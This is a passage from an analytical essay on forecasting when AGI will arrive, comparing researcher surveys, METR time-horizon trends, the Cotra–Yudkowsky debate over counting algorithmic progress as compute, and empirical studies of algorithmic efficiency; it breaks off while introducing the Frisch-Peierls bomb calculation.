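Survey respondents can use all the evidence the isolated person lacks, but surveys rarely show how they used it. The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio, reports the latest survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Researchers gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2042. Answers to the same question had put the 50% date at 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

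The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when ChatGPT came out. Researchers apparently moved their dates because AI had become more impressive than they expected, though no one had learned how much compute AGI would need.

AI Impacts also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The answers gave 2098, 56 years after the date for tasks. A job is made of tasks, so an AI that does every task better should be able to do every job, and the second date has no obvious reason to be later. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* notes that people quote the earlier date far more often, and proposes combining the two.

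The sample has problems too. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% answered, and it analysed 1,580 responses. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite possibility, that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

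*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI more exactly. It must be a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The institute questioned its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

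These medians leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. To include it, one looks for the year by which the conditional probability is 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That falls halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the experts' overall median is roughly 2057. (The figures are medians of many people's answers, so they don't combine exactly.)

The question is also about what panellists will say, which could differ from what will be true. The Forecasting Research Institute had already corrected its reporting of another question of this type. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, thanked it for the correction after the blogger titotal helped to explain the error.

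A small poll from October 2026 shows how little a date may reveal about the reasoning behind it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. Yet 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of the respondents must therefore think both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it already exists or will arrive within five years. They may have good reasons for expecting the breakthrough soon, but the poll doesn't record them.

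A survey thus lets respondents leave unstated how they get from compute to AGI. That is fine if researchers know things they can't put into a formula, and averaging many answers cancels individual mistakes. But averaging doesn't correct for ignorance that everyone shares, so if Yudkowsky is right that nobody knows what AGI will take, surveying 1,580 researchers won't tell us.

### Extending the length of tasks

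Another approach measures what models can do and extends the trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives them software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same work. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to these results and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. The horizon at 80% success is shorter because it requires the model to succeed more often.

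METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In May it measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the best models have reached the limit of what it can measure reliably. The same model had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute had just asked its expert panel, when the 80% horizon stood at 1.5 hours, how high it would be by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours, and the models nearly reached that before the survey closed.

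Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, uses this trend to date the arrival of an "automated coder", defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. He also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one.

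The cut from three years to one removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. In spring 2026 the group put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, so the cut brings the forecast forward by six or seven months. With METR's doubling time of 89 days it would be less than five months, and with a doubling time of seven months it would be 11. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half, so most of the change must have had other causes. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists the switch to METR's newer set of measurements as the first reason.

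The AI Futures Project uses the horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires, rather than only extrapolating them to a date, so its forecast also depends on a compute requirement. This requirement has a better basis than Cotra's because it comes from models that people have built and tested, but the forecasters still have to choose how long a task the coder must manage. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways of setting the requirement, based on how much AI speeds up its developers' work and on AI companies' revenue, and took a weighted mixture of the three. The forecast dates became slightly earlier, and the forecasters became somewhat more confident in them, which is reasonable if the three estimates don't share the same mistake.

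### How long a task is long enough

A horizon already measures ability, so a forecaster who uses it doesn't have to guess what ability a given amount of compute will produce. It also comes in familiar units. People have little sense of whether AGI takes 10³⁰ or 10³⁶ FLOP, but they know roughly how long software projects last, and few projects take a single engineer more than a few years. An AI that reliably finishes a year's work alone seems close to being able to replace the engineer, whatever method produced it. If so, a forecaster can know the threshold without knowing the method, and the second premise of the dilemma fails for this kind of forecast.

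The plausible thresholds are also fairly close together. The table starts from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, counts 2,000 hours as a working year, and assumes steady doubling. (The dates are plain extrapolations and not the AI Futures Project's own.)

| Horizon required at 80% success | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.8 | spring 2028 | autumn 2029 |
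| One working year | 9.3 | summer 2029 | autumn 2031 |
| Three working years | 10.9 | end of 2029 | autumn 2032 |
| Thirty working years | 14.2 | early 2031 | summer 2034 |

A whole career is 360 times as long as a month, or about two and a half orders of magnitude, but using a career instead of a month as the threshold moves the date by less than three years at the faster rate. The middle 70% of Epoch's original estimate of the compute requirement spanned 14 orders of magnitude. Someone who accepts that the right threshold is somewhere in the table therefore has a much narrower range of dates than Cotra or Epoch could offer, even without knowing which row is correct.

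Horizon forecasters can also test themselves along the way, which is what Yudkowsky wanted from anyone who claimed to know when AGI would arrive. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* compares predictions that people registered for 2025 with what happened. The median predictions were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care. This is some evidence that these people can predict next year's benchmark scores, but weaker evidence that they know which score means that AI can replace an engineer.

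Choosing the right row of the table is hard, partly because it depends on the required success rate. At 50% success, Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon is seven doublings from a working year, which brings the date forward to about summer 2028. Whether an engineer who completed half of each year's projects would keep the job depends on what happened to the other half. The choice is also hard because METR uses tasks it can score, while a company has to find out what a customer wants, remember why it abandoned an approach last spring, and notice when a project has stopped making sense. A model could reach a one-year horizon on METR's tasks and still be poor at these, in which case the right row would be further down the table or missing from it.

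Alexander uses the horizon trend himself and takes this possibility seriously. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is already clever enough in some sense, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but lacks the ability to stay on course without getting confused or making things up. If the horizon trend continues, that ability would reach human level near the early end of his range. But he allows that AI could be unsuited to jobs in some way that its present faults hide. It might need to learn continuously, and notes to itself might not be a good enough substitute. Improvement might also slow near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from, or when compute runs short around 2028.

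The trend may not stay smooth either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that particular abilities can appear suddenly while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models were poor at adding large numbers but got much better once people prompted them to work step by step. A similar jump could produce an automated coder before the horizon reaches a year, or one missing ability could delay it until long afterwards.

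Compute also matters for the step from an automated coder to AGI. Forecasters expect automated coders to speed up AI research, but that research also needs computers for experiments. Astral Codex Ten calls this one of the biggest gaps in Alexander's model, because nobody knows how research progresses when there is far more talent than compute. Progress could stop for lack of compute or become extremely fast.

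*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites two pieces of evidence about the early stages. Anthropic researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, though the paper adds that this is likely an overstatement. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, the model beat people 64% of the time. These results suggest that AI already helps a good deal, but people still decide how to use that help, so the results can't show what happens without people involved.

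Horizon forecasts are therefore open to much the same objection, but about the required task length instead of compute. They are a real improvement, because many people would guess that length to within a factor of a hundred, whereas the compute requirement could lie almost anywhere. Shimi could still ask how anyone knows the guess is right, since no company has yet replaced its engineers with AI and measured that AI's horizon.

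### The present spread of dates

Forecasters who avoid an explicit compute requirement disagree as widely as those who use one. Much of the disagreement is about what they are dating.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Company would rather lose its engineers than AI coding | median mid-2028 |
| Participants in the AI Futures Project's 2025 exercise | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | median 2030 |
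| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | median 2034 |
| Researchers, December 2024, in Portfolio | AI better and cheaper at every task | median 2042 |
| The same survey | Machines could do every occupation | median 2098 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | The same | median 2050, if before 2100 |

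*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor autonomously will exist by the end of 2028.

Two groups in the table used similar definitions. Participants in the AI Futures exercise expected AI to beat humans at every cognitive task by 2030, while AI Impacts' researchers gave 2042 for every task of any kind. The two groups differ a lot in background and interests, but their dates are only 12 years apart. Within a single survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 56 years. This suggests that the wording of the question can affect the forecast more than the choice of respondents does.

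The dates have also moved together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, tracks when well-known forecasters expect AGI, using roughly the same definition for all of them, which is AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The dates got earlier in 2023 and 2024 and mostly later in 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. The forecasters seem to be reacting to the same model releases. If they were responding to independent evidence about AGI's difficulty, their changes would probably look less alike.

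Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the latest changes to forecasts, which followed a METR report from inside Anthropic. He agrees with their direction but thinks forecasters should have made many of them months earlier, because the companies had already described how fast they were going. The AI Futures Project has published a further update in response to the report. Mowshowitz disagrees with the project about whether an AI that can fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027, and puts the chance somewhat under 50%.

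## Whether better algorithms can be counted as extra compute

Cotra's model treats a better algorithm as if it were more hardware, which works only if a single number can express how much better the algorithm is. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky doubts that one can, because he expects the builders of AGI to use a different procedure rather than a more efficient version of the one in Cotra's model. OpenPhil, the character who speaks for Cotra's side, asks why the model can't account for a change of procedure in its assumption that the compute needed for a task halves every two or three years.

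### Two tests on the past

Eliezer replies by applying the halving time to earlier years. If the halving time is right, people using old methods should have been able to match a newer result by spending a little more on compute.

One of his cases is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is a Transformer, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. Before that, many language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. Two years is about one halving of the compute required, so a team using only pre-Transformer techniques should have been able to match GPT-2 with around twice its compute.

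His other case is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Ten years is three or four halvings, so the methods of 2006 should have reached professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. But in 2006 researchers were only just publishing a way to train networks with several layers, and it failed with as many as a dozen. From 2006 to 2021, the halving time implies a gain of about fiftyfold. Techniques from before deep learning, with fifty times the compute, should then have been able to reproduce anything that deep learning could do in 2021, which Eliezer plainly thinks is absurd.

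OpenPhil protests that the model fits the past very well. Yudkowsky couldn't guess how they would argue this, so he left their explanation blank and wrote only his reply. He says that anyone looking back over a thousand trends can find one that events followed, but nobody had picked out that trend at the time. Rebutting an argument he left blank is a little unfair, but his warning applies to any trend line that people fit after the event.

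One commenter guessed that OpenPhil would call the halving time an average, with much faster progress on some tasks. No single counterexample could then refute the model, but the forecaster would need a reason to think that progress toward AGI happens at the average rate.

### What Cotra means by a year's requirement

Cotra answered in the comments by defining her model's compute requirement for a given year. The definition uses a hypothetical team of good researchers, about as large as AlphaGo's, that sets out in that year to solve some task within a few years, perhaps two to five. The team has D dollars, which may be more money than exists, to spend on computing, data and low-skilled labour, all in unlimited supply at that year's prices. The technical difficulty of the task in that year is the smallest D with which the team's best plan would succeed. The compute requirement is the amount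 of computing the team would buy under that plan. For example, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so a team that needed to spend ten quadrillion dollars on computing would have had a requirement of 10³³ FLOP.

She admitted that the definition was convoluted and said it was the best she could do after about ten hours of thought. It had to account for the time it takes to turn a large amount of compute into a solution, and still give a meaning to the idea that a task needs less compute over time.

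Cotra's definition makes the backtests easier to pass because it lets the team invent new methods while it works, whereas Yudkowsky holds the methods fixed. A team that started on GPT-2's task at the beginning of 2017 might have come up with something like the Transformer in the time allowed. The definition helps less with Go, because a team that started in 2006 and took five years would have finished in 2011, a year before AlexNet. Cotra thought that a good team could have matched the GPT models a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she wasn't sure of the ratios.

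Her definition doesn't require the team to use any particular algorithm, so it still makes sense if the field changes direction. But the requirement then depends on what good researchers would discover in up to five years, and Yudkowsky says nobody can plot the growth of knowledge. Nobody can run the experiment either, because it would take a team from the past and more money than exists.

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra separates steady improvement from "breakthrough" progress, which takes a task from impossible or astronomically expensive to broadly feasible. Her report did not claim that the halving time covered both. A halving time can describe only steady improvement, because a task that was impossible with the old method has no earlier compute requirement to compare with the new one.

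### Shulman's case for compute

Carl Shulman, who wanted forecasts to focus on hardware, treats AI progress like economic production, with compute, researchers' labour and time as the inputs. Of these, compute has grown by far the most. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that labour produces changes in algorithms. A research staff of constant size still adds new algorithms every year, so slow growth in labour doesn't show that algorithms have contributed little.

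Shulman agreed that if compute and labour had risen in perfect step, nobody could tell from the growth figures which mattered more. He thought other evidence could separate their effects. Researchers can run old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware. They can study events that mainly affected hardware, such as the arrival of graphics chips that could do general computation, or the end of Dennard scaling, after which chipmakers could no longer shrink transistors and run them faster without the chip getting hotter. They can also check whether compute or labour better predicts the results of individual papers. In his view, this evidence showed that hardware contributed more to progress, especially if it gets credit for software that people wrote only because they had bigger computers.

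Kosoy wondered how that could be true of extreme cases. Could alpha-beta pruning, a classic way to search through the moves of a game while skipping those that can't affect the result, match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in compute? Could support vector machines, a popular method before deep learning, match the best image classifiers if they had the same training data? Could ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned people's own sentences into questions, compete with GPT-3 however much it was scaled up? If not, the newer algorithm isn't equivalent to giving the old one two or fifty times more compute, because it does something the old one can't do at all.

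### How far an algorithm can use more compute

Mark Xu, another commenter, proposed a model that explains these cases while keeping the multiplier. In this model, adding compute helps each algorithm within a certain range, and beyond that range the returns fall steeply. Within the old algorithm's range, the new one is only moderately better. With little compute, switching from alpha-beta pruning to AlphaGo's method might help no more than a tenfold increase in compute would, though Xu said he had no idea whether that figure was true. The new algorithm's main advantage is that its range extends much further.

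On this view, new algorithms mostly allow performance to keep rising with compute as it did before. Xu credits them with any improvement in efficiency and attributes the rest to the extra compute. ELIZA can't compete with GPT-3 because more compute stopped improving it almost immediately. Yudkowsky similarly says that one could guess early on that support vector machines would never lead to AGI, because adding compute soon stopped helping.

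Kosoy pointed out that Xu's model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that researchers always find a suitable algorithm soon after the compute for it becomes available, and that performance rises smoothly with compute even as one algorithm replaces another. She found the second assumption suspicious because there is no obvious reason for very different algorithms to lie on the same curve.

She granted that the model could support a biological upper bound. People will match evolution's results once they have as much compute as it had, or sooner if its algorithm wasn't the best for that compute. But Cotra puts most weight on the neural-network anchors, which extend the relation between size and training compute in today's networks. If these networks are near the end of their range, their successors may follow a completely different relation.

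Xu answered that a forecaster could express the requirement in 2020 FLOP and convert the FLOP of later years at an exchange rate that improves smoothly. Kosoy then asked what a 2020-equivalent FLOP was. If the algorithms of 2020 level off well short of AGI, no realistic number of 2020 FLOP would produce it, so the exchange rate would have no meaning. The forecaster could instead imagine the performance curve continuing past the point where the real algorithms level off. But that requires knowing how much performance AGI takes, and there is no rating of real-world ability like the ones chess players have. Cotra's neural-network anchors wouldn't supply the required level even if there were, since they don't use such a rating.

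Kokotajlo told Kosoy that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough with the ideas of 2020. Kosoy replied that she had asked what the number meant, not how large it was. But if Kokotajlo is right, the number means the amount of compute at which a project using 2020 methods would succeed. The exchange rate therefore depends on the same condition as Karnofsky's upper bound, which is that something close to those methods would work at some size. Xu acknowledged that the starting estimate could be wrong in the same way that a 1950 estimate of the watts needed for transformative AI would have been.

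### Old and new chess programs

Chess has a rating, so people could test some of this. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano proposed an experiment to separate absolute improvements in chess software from changes that only adapt it to faster machines. The usual measures of software progress mix the two and depend on the hardware used for the test.

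In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano reported results from another researcher, Hippke, that compared Fritz, the winner of the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship, with the much later Stockfish 8. The comparison was limited to compute used during play, so it excluded the newest versions of Stockfish, which contain a neural network that takes compute to develop. A team with modern software could have won the 1995 championship while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner did, and a team with modern hardware could have spent well over 1,000 times less. By this measure hardware had contributed far more, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

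With the same programs, the order reverses if the target is the standard of play in 2015. The old programs basically can't reach that standard by running on bigger machines, so better software becomes much more important than better hardware.

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke finds that Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 under tournament conditions, and still about 3,000 with the compute of an ordinary 1997 processor. (A player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as many points as the opponent.) In 1997 IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a chip people could buy in 1994. By his estimate, the software of the time lagged behind what the hardware allowed by about ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute.

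The modest factor of 50 supports Cotra, since it shows that a multiplier can summarise decades of software progress on a fixed task. But the programs of 2020 could not already do what an AGI would do. A forecaster in 2020 was more like someone in 1995 trying to predict when computers would play chess at the level of 2015. If that person had tried to work out how large a machine Fritz would need to play that well, they would have got an enormous number or no number at all, and any date they predicted from it would have been far too late.

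Charlie Steiner, another commenter, also thought the chess results weakened Shulman's argument. A fixed chess program's rating rises only about as fast as the logarithm of its compute. If real-world ability rises that slowly or more slowly, the rapid fall in the price of computing doesn't show that hardware is the main cause of progress. Shulman answered that new algorithms work badly on old hardware, which suggests that programmers are largely adapting their software to bigger machines. Steiner noted that modern Stockfish beats historical programs on equal hardware, at least on computers with enough memory to load it. He accepted that software adapts to hardware, but thought software advances might still change the compute AGI needs by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and be much harder to predict than hardware advances.

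### How people measure algorithmic progress

The simplest method is to hold performance fixed, as Hernandez and Brown did in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the source of Cotra's 44-fold gain on AlexNet. They also cited a 2013 study in which Katja Grace found that, in areas including chess, Go and physics simulations, better algorithms had generally contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Grace advised treating these figures as optimistic, since problems that are easy to measure and improving quickly attract the most attention.

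Cotra also had evidence from mixed integer programming, a type of mathematical optimisation problem. On fixed hardware, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of these problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Christiano's reading of Grace's study gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra assumed a halving time of 24 to 42 months, which was at the slow end of her evidence or beyond it.

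According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that the measured rate varies by a factor of ten depending on the difficulty of the task. On an easy task like AlexNet's, researchers have already made most of the simple improvements, whereas the most advanced models leave more room for improvement. This explains why Cotra's rate was too low, but it also means that anyone who applies a measured rate to AGI has to assume that AGI resembles the task used to measure it.

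For language models, researchers often use a more indirect method, estimating how much of the improvement in published models came from extra compute and calling the rest algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the growth in output that measured inputs don't explain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues used data on hundreds of models to estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling in efficiency about every eight months. But better algorithms and larger training runs arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. The economist Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the estimate by about a factor of ten.

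### Gains that depend on the size of the training run

Ho's figure is a total that doesn't identify the inventions behind it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find them. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. They also found that the gains overlap. Multiplying the separate improvements, including the change to the Transformer itself, predicted that the modern network would need 21.7 times less compute than an older one, but the actual figure was 7.9. Including estimates from other studies for untested improvements, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76. Ho's figure of 22,000 is nearly 300 times as large.

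They suspected that the missing gains appear only in large training runs, so they trained networks of different sizes and compared how quickly they improved. To see why this matters, suppose the avoidable part of a network's loss falls as compute to the power −a with the old method and −b with the new one. The saving from the new method is then

f(C) = k × C^(1 − a/b)

C is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance, f(C) is the factor by which the new method reduces that compute, and k is a constant. If a and b are equal, f is the same for every C, and the new method is equivalent to a fixed multiple of compute. If b is larger than a, the saving grows with C. For example, if a is four fifths of b, every hundredfold increase in C makes the saving about 2.5 times larger.

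Replacing the Transformer's later components with older ones hardly changed the exponent, so those improvements are close to fixed multipliers. Replacing the Transformer with an LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network from before 2017, did change the exponent. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to 2017 compute levels gave a saving of about 77-fold.

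This comes close to running Yudkowsky's first backtest. He said Cotra's halving time implied that recurrent networks could match GPT-2 with about twice its compute. The true factor now looks more like several tens, which agrees with other studies. Ho's team attributed a 60-fold gain to the same change, and in 2025 Sanderson and colleagues estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain for runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP. So Yudkowsky was right that a single slow rate misrepresents this piece of history. But in the range tested, it seems that extra compute could still make up for using the older method, though the multiplier was large and depended on scale. The Go backtest has no comparable measurement.

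Extending the curves to the scale of 2023 training runs, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The change to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from a change in how developers divided compute between network size and data. An influential 2020 paper had recommended putting more of the compute into size, but Hoffmann's team at DeepMind showed in 2022 that size and data should grow together. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from improvements that help equally at every size.

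| Measurement | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet-level image classification, 2012–2019, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | 44-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Cotra's assumption for a transformative model | capped, depending on the anchor | 1.2- to 1.4-fold |
| Language models, 2012–2023, Ho and colleagues | 22,000-fold | 2.8-fold |
| The same with Whitfill's correction | about 2,000-fold | about 2-fold |
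| Language models at 2023 compute, Gundlach and colleagues | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Language models in small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues | under 100-fold | about 1.5-fold at most |

(Some of the yearly figures are conversions from totals or halving times.) The last two rows cover the same years, but the small-run total includes estimates for training data and for the way models split text into tokens, which the larger total leaves out. Even so, the larger total is more than forty times as big, mostly because the Transformer saves more compute in larger runs. In runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give hardware. This supports Shulman's view that much of what looks like progress in software depends on having more compute, and it fits his observation that new algorithms don't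 help much on old machines.

These results also give Yudkowsky some support. Nearly three quarters of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from one change of architecture. Shimi had read him as saying that progress is slower than Cotra's rate most of the time and much faster just after a major change of method, and the results seem to fit that pattern. A halving time fitted to the whole period hides this unevenness and can't predict when the next such change will come.

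The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rely on a very long extrapolation, and small errors in the exponents would change the totals a good deal. However, the two changes that depend on scale still account for most of the gain if the difference in exponents is 25% larger or smaller. Few people have tried to get the best out of large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow their gap with Transformers. Similarly, researchers long thought that a simple training procedure was much worse for Transformers than the usual one, until a 2025 study found only a small difference with the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test the effects of training data or of the reinforcement learning that has become important since 2023.

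Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also divides algorithms into those that depend on compute and those that don't, partly by looking at which models used them. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer short of hardware, as a company that used its algorithms to reach frontier performance without frontier compute. This is consistent with the LSTM results, because even a small DeepSeek run uses far more compute than those experiments did. DeepSeek's example suggests that a developer with far less compute than the leaders can still benefit from the newest methods.

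### Which old method to compare with

When savings depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers divided into parts, only a few of which work on any given input. If each model in a series were trained with more compute than the one before, their efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as training runs get larger. But the same models would always be about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the rate of progress relative to that baseline would be zero.

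Cotra stated her requirement in terms of the methods of 2020, when the Transformer was already three years old, so the 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers shouldn't count as progress towards it. That leaves 3.7 times 2.6, or a little under tenfold, of the total for 2023, and some of that also came before 2020. At the rate she assumed, the gain over three years would have been a little over twofold. Progress may still have beaten her assumption, but on this accounting a large part of it came from correcting one mistake about the size of networks, which developers could only do once.

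In 2021, Yudkowsky used mixture-of-experts as an example of a small change of method that might upset Cotra's calculation, though he didn't expect it to succeed. Developers have since used it in leading models, and by one estimate it roughly halves the compute needed, which matches one of the halvings in Cotra's calculation. In this case, a different way of using compute was equivalent to a fixed amount of extra compute.

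Reasoning models are harder to count as extra compute. Since 2024 developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, which moves some of the computing from training to use. Ho and a co-author estimated in 2025 that this improved performance about as much as using ten times more compute in the main phase of training. That figure describes the gain in performance but leaves out the cost of running the models, which is much higher than before. A forecaster who wants to know what AGI will cost needs both.

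According to Astral Codex Ten, the multiplier has worked well overall. Improvements since 2020 have been measurable in effective FLOP, and no new paradigm has appeared that can't be measured that way. This is a fair objection to the stronger version of Yudkowsky's claim, that no multiplier exists. But leading models have been based on the Transformer for the whole period, and Gundlach's team found that the gains from improving a single architecture are nearly constant across scale. The period therefore provides little evidence of what happens to the multiplier when the architecture changes.

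### What a changing multiplier does to a forecast

While compute grows at a steady rate, a forecaster can often ignore how savings from better algorithms depend on scale. Training runs and savings grow together, so multiplying the two trends describes the past reasonably well. Ignoring the dependence causes errors when compute growth slows. Cotra assumed that spending would eventually reach a ceiling while algorithms kept improving until they hit a separate limit. If many improvements help only in larger runs, algorithmic progress would slow at about the same time as spending. Researchers would also find it harder to discover such improvements, since a method that works well at large scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even worse than the method it replaces.

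This matters for forecasts in which AI takes over AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the usual model as C = A × T, where C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. In that model, a sudden jump in A raises capability by the same factor even if nobody builds another data centre. In an alternative model in an appendix, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers could then invent excellent algorithms and still have to wait for hardware. The paper says that 2025 research shows "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong, which is stronger wording than Gundlach's team uses for its own small experiments.

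The dependence on scale can also bring AGI closer. Suppose a new method saves tenfold on a run that would take 10²⁵ FLOP with the old one, and the old method's exponent is again four fifths of the new one's. If AGI would take 10³⁵ FLOP with the old method, the new method would save a thousandfold, and a forecaster who applied the tenfold saving would put the requirement a hundred times too high. With different exponents the error could be negligible or much larger, and measuring it directly would take training runs far larger than developers can afford.

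## Whether a known requirement means the technology is near

There are several ways to know how much compute AGI requires, and only one of them implies that AGI is near. According to the last step of Shimi's dilemma, however, anyone who knew the requirement would know how to build AGI and would therefore be close to building it.

### What a forecaster might know

A forecaster might know how much compute is enough for AGI without knowing how to build it. If a reliable oracle announced that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough, people could work out when a project could afford that much, but they wouldn't know what program to run, so AGI might arrive long after the compute did.

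A forecaster might know a method that needs far more compute than anyone has. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* describes a researcher in 1960 who would breed programs in an evolutionary tournament of about 10⁴³ operations. The IBM 7090, one of the fastest computers of that time, did roughly 100,000 floating-point operations a second, so the tournament would have taken it about 3 × 10³⁰ years, or some 200 billion billion times the age of the universe.

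This researcher could still have made a forecast. A 7090 running for a year does about 3 × 10¹² operations, about 30 orders of magnitude too few for the tournament. At three orders of magnitude per decade, the rate that Yudkowsky's Moravec uses, one machine could run it in a year by about 2060. So the researcher could have had a method, a requirement and a date a century away, which Shimi's dilemma doesn't allow for.

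The date would have been only a soft upper bound. It would also have been rough, because Yudkowsky remembers the figure for evolution as ten to the forty-something.

AGI is near only when somebody has a method they can afford now or soon, and even then they have to make it work. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, gwern, who writes about AI, points out that Moravec treated hardware as something research needs before it can properly start, and compared the research to seeds that take time to sprout. Deep learning, gwern adds, didn't take off the moment computing got cheap enough. Kosoy replies that if researchers always find a good algorithm soon after the hardware for it appears, the seeds should sprout quickly. Cotra's definition of the requirement gives her hypothetical team two to five years.

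### Three requirements that people calculated early

The history of technology offers a test of the dilemma's last step, though neither Yudkowsky nor Shimi uses it this way. In at least three cases somebody calculated a physical requirement before anyone could meet it, so one can look at how long the technology then took. (Yudkowsky does discuss one of the three, the atomic bomb, but for a different purpose.)

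In March 1940 two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham wrote a memorandum for the British government about a uranium bomb. A bomb needs a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. If the lump of uranium is too small, too many neutrons escape through the surface. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, calculated the smallest sphere of uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily, that would explode:

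critical radius = 0.8 × λ, where λ = 1 / (n × σ)

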